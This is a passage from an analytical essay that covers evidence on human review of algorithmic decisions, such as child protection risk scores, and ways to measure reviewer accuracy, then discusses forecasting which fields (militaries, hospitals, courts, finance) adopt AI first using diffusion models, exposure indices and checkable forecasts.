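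Green proposes requiring agencies to justify the use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm. This would slow adoption, and a small agency might struggle to produce the evidence.

Others can reply to Green that well-designed review does catch errors, and a study of child protection supports them. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff see a risk score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether to investigate a report about a child. A technical fault made some of these scores wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to reject it. Staff did not know which scores were wrong, but they could compare each score with the caller's account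 and the family's records. Many of the errors were small, so the study is weaker evidence of how staff would handle large ones.

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) measured how access to a similar score affected children. Their randomized trial covered 4,681 reports at another child protection agency, where teams of about five discussed each report. When teams had access to the score, hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score gave them more time to consider how a family's situation had changed.

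The researchers also estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This estimate is less certain, because the trial had no group in which the algorithm made the decisions. The trial included about 170 workers, so it is still broader evidence than the Dane County study, which Grimon and Mills note involved only one judge.

These results suggest that people can oversee algorithms, but not that merely requiring a person to be involved is enough. The child protection teams had independent information, colleagues to question them and real freedom to disagree, while a doctor with a minute to approve a note may have none of these. Green is therefore still right to demand evidence about each oversight arrangement.

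### What to measure before relying on review

It is easy to record how often reviewers overrule an AI, but that rate doesn't measure whether they improve accuracy. Suppose two offices each use an AI system that gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right, and reviewers in each office overrule it 60 times. In the first office, 45 of those changes correct an error and 15 spoil a right answer, which raises accuracy to 93%. In the second, the numbers are reversed and accuracy falls to 87%.

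To tell these offices apart, an institution has to record the reviewer's opinion before seeing the AI's answer, the AI's answer, and the reviewer's final decision. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends this for medical imaging, along with counting changes from right to wrong as well as corrections. Recording a first opinion on every case would be expensive, but a random sample would be enough. The results would also provide the error-catching and false-alarm rates used in the checking formula for multi-step work.

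The institution can also plant known errors among ordinary items, as the medical trials did, provided it removes them before they can affect anyone. If reviewers catch all of 29 planted errors, it can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of errors of that kind. Like other tests of a whole job, this one has to run under normal working conditions, including the usual pressure to agree. The institution should repeat it when the workload rises or the model changes.

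When the right answer is hard to know, the institution can compare outcomes with and without the tool. A court never learns whether a defendant it jailed would have returned for trial, so it cannot find every mistake by checking a log of decisions. Dane County showed judges the score in a random half of cases, which took little extra work because staff were already calculating it. Comparing the two halves shows whether the tool helps the judge. To find out whether the judge makes up for the tool's errors, researchers also have to estimate what would have happened if the court had followed every recommendation.

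## Can the order in which fields adopt AI be forecast?

Knowing the order in which fields have adopted AI so far would help forecast which will adopt it next. The table compares the four fields, and its last row gives the best evidence available around the time each began to rely on predictive AI.

| | Militaries | Hospitals | Courts | Financial firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early use | Project Maven, 2017 | Epic's sepsis model, 2018 | Parole scores, 1930s | General credit score, 1989 |
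| Routine use | Targeting support from 2022, on a far larger scale in 2026 | Predictive models in about two-thirds of US hospitals by 2023 | COMPAS in most New York probation departments by 2010 | Credit scores in US mortgage lending from the mid-1990s |
| Generative AI | 1.5 million Pentagon staff used commercial AI tools by June 2026 | 77% of US hospitals in 2025 | 22% of US federal judges surveyed used AI weekly or daily in 2025 | 56% of British firms' AI systems in 2026 |
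| Best test evidence at the time | 60% accuracy on tanks in 2024, against 84% for analysts | AUC of 0.63 in the first prominent outside test, 2021 | 71% accuracy, published in 2012 | Firms' own records of losses, mostly unpublished |

Which field adopted AI first depends on what counts as AI. Courts were first if predictive AI includes points scores worked out on paper. If it includes only machine-learning models, finance was first, with Falcon, a fraud detector that banks could buy from 1992. Rogelberg (2026) notes in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* that the US Defense Department was experimenting with AI for logistics in the 1960s, even though militaries look like late adopters.

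Courts probably rank last in adopting generative AI. The other three fields are hard to rank because the hospital figure is a count of institutions, the British figure a count of systems and the military figure a count of people. The order can also change within months. Rogelberg reports that 80,000 Pentagon staff, about 2% of the workforce, used commercial AI tools in December 2025. Six months later, the share was 43%.

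Hospitals can look like early or late adopters of AI depending on what a survey asks. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* covered 1,692 doctors, and The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption* reports that 81% used AI in their practices. But a survey by Doximity, a professional network for doctors, found that although 73% of hospitals had tools such as AI scribes, only 29% of doctors used them.

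Measured adoption rates also depend on who is surveyed. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* cites two surveys that found about 9% and 72% of businesses using AI. The results differ mainly because the second survey included far more large corporations. In Brookings' own survey from June 2025, 62% of workers in finance, insurance and real estate used AI at work, compared with 53% in health care. Fewer than 50 respondents worked in finance, so the nine-point lead could easily be due to chance.

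### What makes a technology spread quickly

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches published a study of hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed that American farmers began planting widely in the 1930s. For each state, he fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of corn land planted with the new seed, and described the curve by when it began, how steeply it rose and where it leveled off. Iowa went from 10% to 90% of its eventual level in about four years, while Texas took about twice as long. Farmers switched faster where the seed added more to their profits, and seed companies entered the most promising markets first.

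The order of adoption therefore depended on sellers as well as buyers. The same may be true of hospital AI, which often comes with the records software.

In 1961, Edwin Mansfield, another economist, studied 12 innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railroads. The time it took for half the firms to adopt an innovation ranged from about one to 15 years. Innovations spread faster when they were more profitable and required a smaller investment. This fits the rapid spread of cheap chatbots, but both economists were explaining adoption that had already happened. A forecaster has to estimate AI's profitability before most firms have used it.

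The sociologist Everett Rogers proposed a broader list of causes in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). An innovation should spread faster if it has a clear advantage over the old method, fits existing habits, is simple, can be tried on a small scale and produces results that others can see. AI scribes do well on all five. The advantage of AI for breast screening is large but takes years to see.

Rogers's list of attributes can correctly predict that an unreliable product, such as an AI scribe, will spread, because its convenience is easier to see than its rare errors. The list is less useful for ranking fields in advance because it doesn't weight the attributes. Epic's original sepsis model, for example, fitted easily into existing software but irritated its users, and someone who knew only that could have predicted either success or failure.

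### The Bass model

In 1969 Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, turned the S-shaped curve into a forecasting formula. F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted. In each period, the share who newly adopt is

(p + qF)(1 − F).

The number p measures how readily people adopt without copying others, and q measures how strongly earlier adopters influence the rest. The factor 1 − F is the share who have not yet adopted.

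Suppose p = 0.03 and q = 0.4 for a new hospital tool. In the first year, 3% of hospitals adopt it. In the second year, another 4.1% adopt it, calculated as (0.03 + 0.4 × 0.03) × 0.97, which brings the total to 7.1%. The number of new adopters per year peaks in year eight and then falls as fewer hospitals are left to adopt.

This assumes that every hospital eventually adopts the tool. The table compares it with a second tool that has p = 0.075 and q = 0.47 and that only 40% of hospitals will ever want. Both columns show the share of all hospitals that have adopted each tool.

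| Year | All hospitals eventually adopt | Only 40% eventually adopt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| 6 | 38.4% | 30.3% |
| 10 | 80.8% | 39.3% |

After three years, adoption of the two tools differs by 0.2 percentage points, far too little for a survey to detect, but by year ten one is in about twice as many hospitals as the other. Early data leave p, q and the final level of adoption uncertain because many combinations of the three produce nearly the same early growth.

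Real surveys are also noisy. In FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a series in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's public database, the share of employed Americans using generative AI for work was 33.3%, 31.0% and 32.7% in three consecutive quarters. Estimates for smaller groups fluctuate more. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* shows the share of work hours assisted by generative AI for workers in the sciences rising from 3.2% to 12.7% in two quarters and then falling to 10.1%.

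Forecasters can borrow p and q from an older product, but they have to choose which product to use. The spread of electronic health records may be a poor guide to the spread of AI scribes, because hospitals received large federal payments to adopt the records.

### Which armed forces adopt first

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that armed forces adopt an innovation more readily when each unit is cheap, especially if companies already sell the technology to civilians, and when it requires little reorganization. Aircraft carriers were expensive and required navies to fight differently, so few countries acquired large fleets of them.

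On this theory, chatbots should spread quickly through armed forces, while a system that changes how officers choose targets should take longer. The Pentagon's experience roughly fits. Its use of commercial AI tools rose sharply in six months, whereas Maven took about five years to go from analyzing video to supporting targeting in a war. But the theory compares armed forces with one another, so forecasters can't use it to predict whether armed forces will adopt AI before hospitals do.

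### Exposure indices

An exposure index scores how much of an occupation's work AI could in principle do or speed up. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published the best-known one in 2023. They asked people and GPT-4 to judge whether a language model, either by itself or with additional software, could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality.

The index comes in three versions, α, β and ζ, which give the second group of tasks no credit, half credit and full credit. If an occupation has 20 tasks, and a model could speed up four by itself and another eight with additional software, its scores are 20%, 40% and 60%. No data can show which amount of credit is right. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) builds a newer index and finds that this credit for software nobody has built yet is the largest difference between the newer index and the leading 2023 one.

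In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues compared such predictions with actual use. They surveyed American workers in four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026. Each worker saw the ten most important tasks for their occupation, picked the ones they did and said which of those they used generative AI for. The table shows how much of the difference in use between occupations each index explained.

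| Index | What it measures | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues, 2021 | Overlap between the abilities a job needs and what AI can do | 53% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, ζ | Tasks sped up, full credit for future software | 50% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, β | The same, half credit | 40% |
| Webb, 2020 | Overlap between job tasks and AI patents | 23% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, α | The same as ζ, no credit | 5% |
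| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2018 | Suitability for machine learning | 1% |

The best indices predicted the order of adoption fairly well, especially Felten's, which came out before ChatGPT. But a forecaster in 2023 would not have known which index to trust, and the version of Eloundou's index that assumed no extra software was almost useless.

Some of the errors are directly relevant to the four fields. Based on ζ, Bick and colleagues would have expected 52% of bank tellers to use generative AI, but only 18% did. For prescribing treatments, the prediction was 26% and actual use was 5%. Use for legal research was higher than predicted, at 50% rather than 28%. The researchers suggest that privacy, liability and rigid procedures keep AI from being used for some of the work it could do.

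A second test, in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026), used the same worker survey, so it is not fully independent of the first. Across 141 occupations, it found a correlation of 0.73 between AI use and Eloundou's ζ. Use correlated more strongly, at 0.77, with the rise in exposure between chatbots and later reasoning models, as measured by the paper's own index. However, the researchers had language models produce the ratings for that index after much of the adoption had happened, so the result explains adoption more than it forecasts it. Exposure to the AI that preceded chatbots had a correlation of about zero with use, which fits the courts' early adoption of risk scores and late adoption of generative AI.

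Exposure indices may also partly measure how much people use computers in general. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) studied 5,762 workers and found that the link between exposure and AI use fell by about a third, from 0.226 to 0.149, after accounting for their use of other workplace technologies. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) likewise found a weaker but still substantial link among European workers after adjusting for skills, industry and type of workplace.

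*The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) reports that exposure explains 61% to 81% of the variation between countries in the use of three companies' AI products. Countries with many exposed office jobs are probably also richer and better connected, so exposure may cause only part of the variation attributed to it.

These studies measure use by individuals, so none of them tests the order in which institutions adopt AI. Most of the indices also rely on the US government's occupation database, which has no task data for specifically military jobs, so they cannot cover the military, the field where AI has spread most dramatically.

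### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Radiology did adopt AI early, and most of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized are for imaging. But radiologists are still in short supply, and following Hinton's advice would have made the shortage worse. Even the successful Swedish screening trial kept at least one radiologist reading every mammogram. Hinton later said that he had meant only reading images and that he had been wrong about the timing.

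In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne ranked 702 occupations by the likelihood that computers could take them over. They estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two. The table compares some of their estimates with the share of workers in Bick and colleagues' survey who used generative AI.

| Occupation | Probability of automation, 2013 | Use of generative AI, 2025–2026 |
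|---|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | 99% | 27% |
| Bank tellers | 98% | 18% |
| Receptionists | 96% | 8% |
| Software developers | 4% to 13% | 79% |
| Chief executives | 2% | 80% |

These are striking examples rather than a random sample, but they show that the ranking was a poor guide to who would use generative AI. Frey and Osborne, however, were writing about replacing workers and did not have chatbots in mind. Older software could, for example, replace a bank teller who never uses a language model.

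More recently, *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicted that AI will keep spreading slowly in tasks where mistakes can have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor had reviewed about 50 uses of models that predict what individuals will do, such as whether they will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They attribute this largely to safety concerns and regulation.

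The civilian evidence is mixed. Few judges let AI draft rulings, and few British financial firms give AI agents broad autonomy, as the essay would predict. Hospitals fit the forecast less well. The essay uses Epic's sepsis model to explain why dangerous uses spread slowly, yet hundreds of hospitals had switched the model on before outsiders showed how badly it worked. AI scribes have also spread very fast. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that drafting a note is not a high-stakes task, but a wrong dose in a note can harm a patient. Nobody can score the forecast precisely without a figure for "slowly" and a list of the tasks that count as high-stakes.

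The essay explicitly excludes military AI, so Maven does not refute it. In *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (2026), Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues that this exception is large. Sullivan points out that armed forces compete with enemies, that taxpayers and civilians bear many of the consequences of failure, and that secrecy hides mistakes. All three encourage early adoption. Sullivan's contrast with cautious hospitals looks overstated, given how many hospitals have bought AI scribes.

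One forecast about a particular use of AI has done well. In March 2025, the Peterson Health Technology Institute judged in *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* that AI scribes were "poised to become one of the fastest technology adoptions in healthcare history". The hospital survey later that year supported this. But the forecast included no number or deadline, and scribes were already spreading when it appeared.

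The best numerical forecasts come from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a series of monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts. According to a prediction-market page, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, the panel forecast that people would use generative AI in 4% of American work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. The first forecast seems to have been too low, since a Federal Reserve study put the share at 5.7% by August 2025, according to the training company AI CERTs.

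The second is on course. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share rose from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would reach about 8% by the end of 2027.

No forecasting panel or prediction market appears to have published a resolved forecast of which of the four fields would adopt AI first. Researchers now have better data for such questions. The St. Louis Fed's *FRED Adds Data About the Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence* announced 137 data series, some broken down by industry and occupation.

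### Six possible predictors

The explanations for early adoption suggest several features that might predict the order in which fields adopt AI. The clearest fact about the current order is that courts trail in generative AI, so a useful predictor should at least put them last.

| A field should adopt sooner if | Does this put courts last? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders bear the cost of errors | No | Defendants bear much of the cost of a court's errors |
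| It gets fast feedback | Partly | Militaries often get slow and incomplete feedback too |
| It faces strong rivals | Yes | Hospitals adopted scribes fast without an enemy to beat |
| It can reverse its decisions | Partly | Militaries adopted AI for irreversible strikes |
| It needs no outside approval | No | A judge can open a chatbot without asking a regulator |
| It can easily divide its work | Unclear | Courts can separate research from deciding |

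Rivalry is the best predictor of which fields will adopt AI first, but it is hard to measure before adoption. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that an unsubstantiated story about an arms race is speeding up the rollout of untested military AI. If so, a forecaster would need to know how threatened officials feel as well as how strong their rivals are.

Other predictors work better within a field than between fields. In the United States, software that reads mammograms needs FDA authorization and an AI scribe generally does not, which helps explain why the two products spread at different speeds even though they are sold to the same hospitals. Feedback also varies within a field. Sullivan describes a Ukrainian program that lets foreign companies test weapons at the front and get expert feedback almost at once, but an army may never learn how many people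 on a target list were wrongly identified.

### Why four fields are too few

A predictor that put all four fields in the right order would still be weak evidence. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, so a predictor that ranked the fields at random would match the true one about 4% of the time. With six independent random predictors, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is

1 − (23/24)⁶ ≈ 23%.

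If a researcher also accepted a predictor that got the order exactly backward, and claimed it had the opposite effect, the chance would rise to about 41%. Trying several definitions of adoption would raise the chance further.

These calculations assume that the researcher chose the predictors without knowing the answer. Anyone who has read about Maven already knows that rivalry will look important. A fair test would fix the definition of adoption and the predictors first, then apply them to fields that were not used to choose them, such as schools, farming or policing.

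### Forecasting particular uses

Forecasting particular uses makes more sense than forecasting whole fields. In the survey of federal judges, 30% used AI for legal research but only 1.8% used it to draft documents filed in cases. A single forecast for "courts" would have to average the two. Broad sector reviews also combine different uses. Buenaventura, Shenk and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Sectoral Transformation*, conclude that most AI in both health care and finance has fairly low capabilities. That finding is useful background, but it does not distinguish a fraud alert from an AI agent that moves money.

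In the worker survey, Bick and colleagues also found that occupation explained less than 18% of the variation in whether workers used generative AI. This suggests that broad categories hide large differences in adoption among people doing much the same job.

A forecaster can start with how fast similar products spread, then ask who can approve the purchase, what that person will notice in the first month, whether the buyer's current supplier offers the product, and whether a regulator has to agree. By these standards, card-fraud alerts were likely to be adopted early. An agent that approves loans is less likely to be, because it gives slower feedback and carries more legal risk.

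There are far more uses of AI than fields, so researchers could test a predictor on 30 or 40 uses. These would not be independent cases, because many share a supplier or a regulator, and one new law could speed up or stop several at once. Conditions in the field still matter, but mainly as one input to a forecast about a particular use.

### Three forecasts that can be checked

A checkable forecast needs a number, a date and a source for checking the result, and it should include a probability. The three forecasts below are judgments based on the trends and obstacles described above.

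- At least 35% of doctors in Doximity's next comparable survey will use AI scribes (probability 85%). The share rose from 20% to 29% in less than a year, and doctors who try a scribe notice the benefit quickly.
- Fewer than 10% of US federal judges will say they use AI to draft documents filed in cases, if researchers repeat the 2025 survey by the end of 2027 (75%). Judges sign their rulings personally and have seen colleagues embarrassed, though better models could change their minds.
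- Fewer than 10% of firms will have AI agents with broad autonomy in the next British survey of AI in finance, likely in 2028 (70%). The figure was 2% in 2026. This is the least certain of the three, because 46% of firms already had agents that act within fixed rules and could loosen those rules quickly.

A similar forecast for Maven would be harder to settle, because the Pentagon decides which numbers to publish and when.

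One common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The scribe forecast would score 0.02 if it came true and 0.72 if it did not, while someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Three forecasts are too few to tell skill from luck, so a serious attempt would need dozens, published before the results came in.
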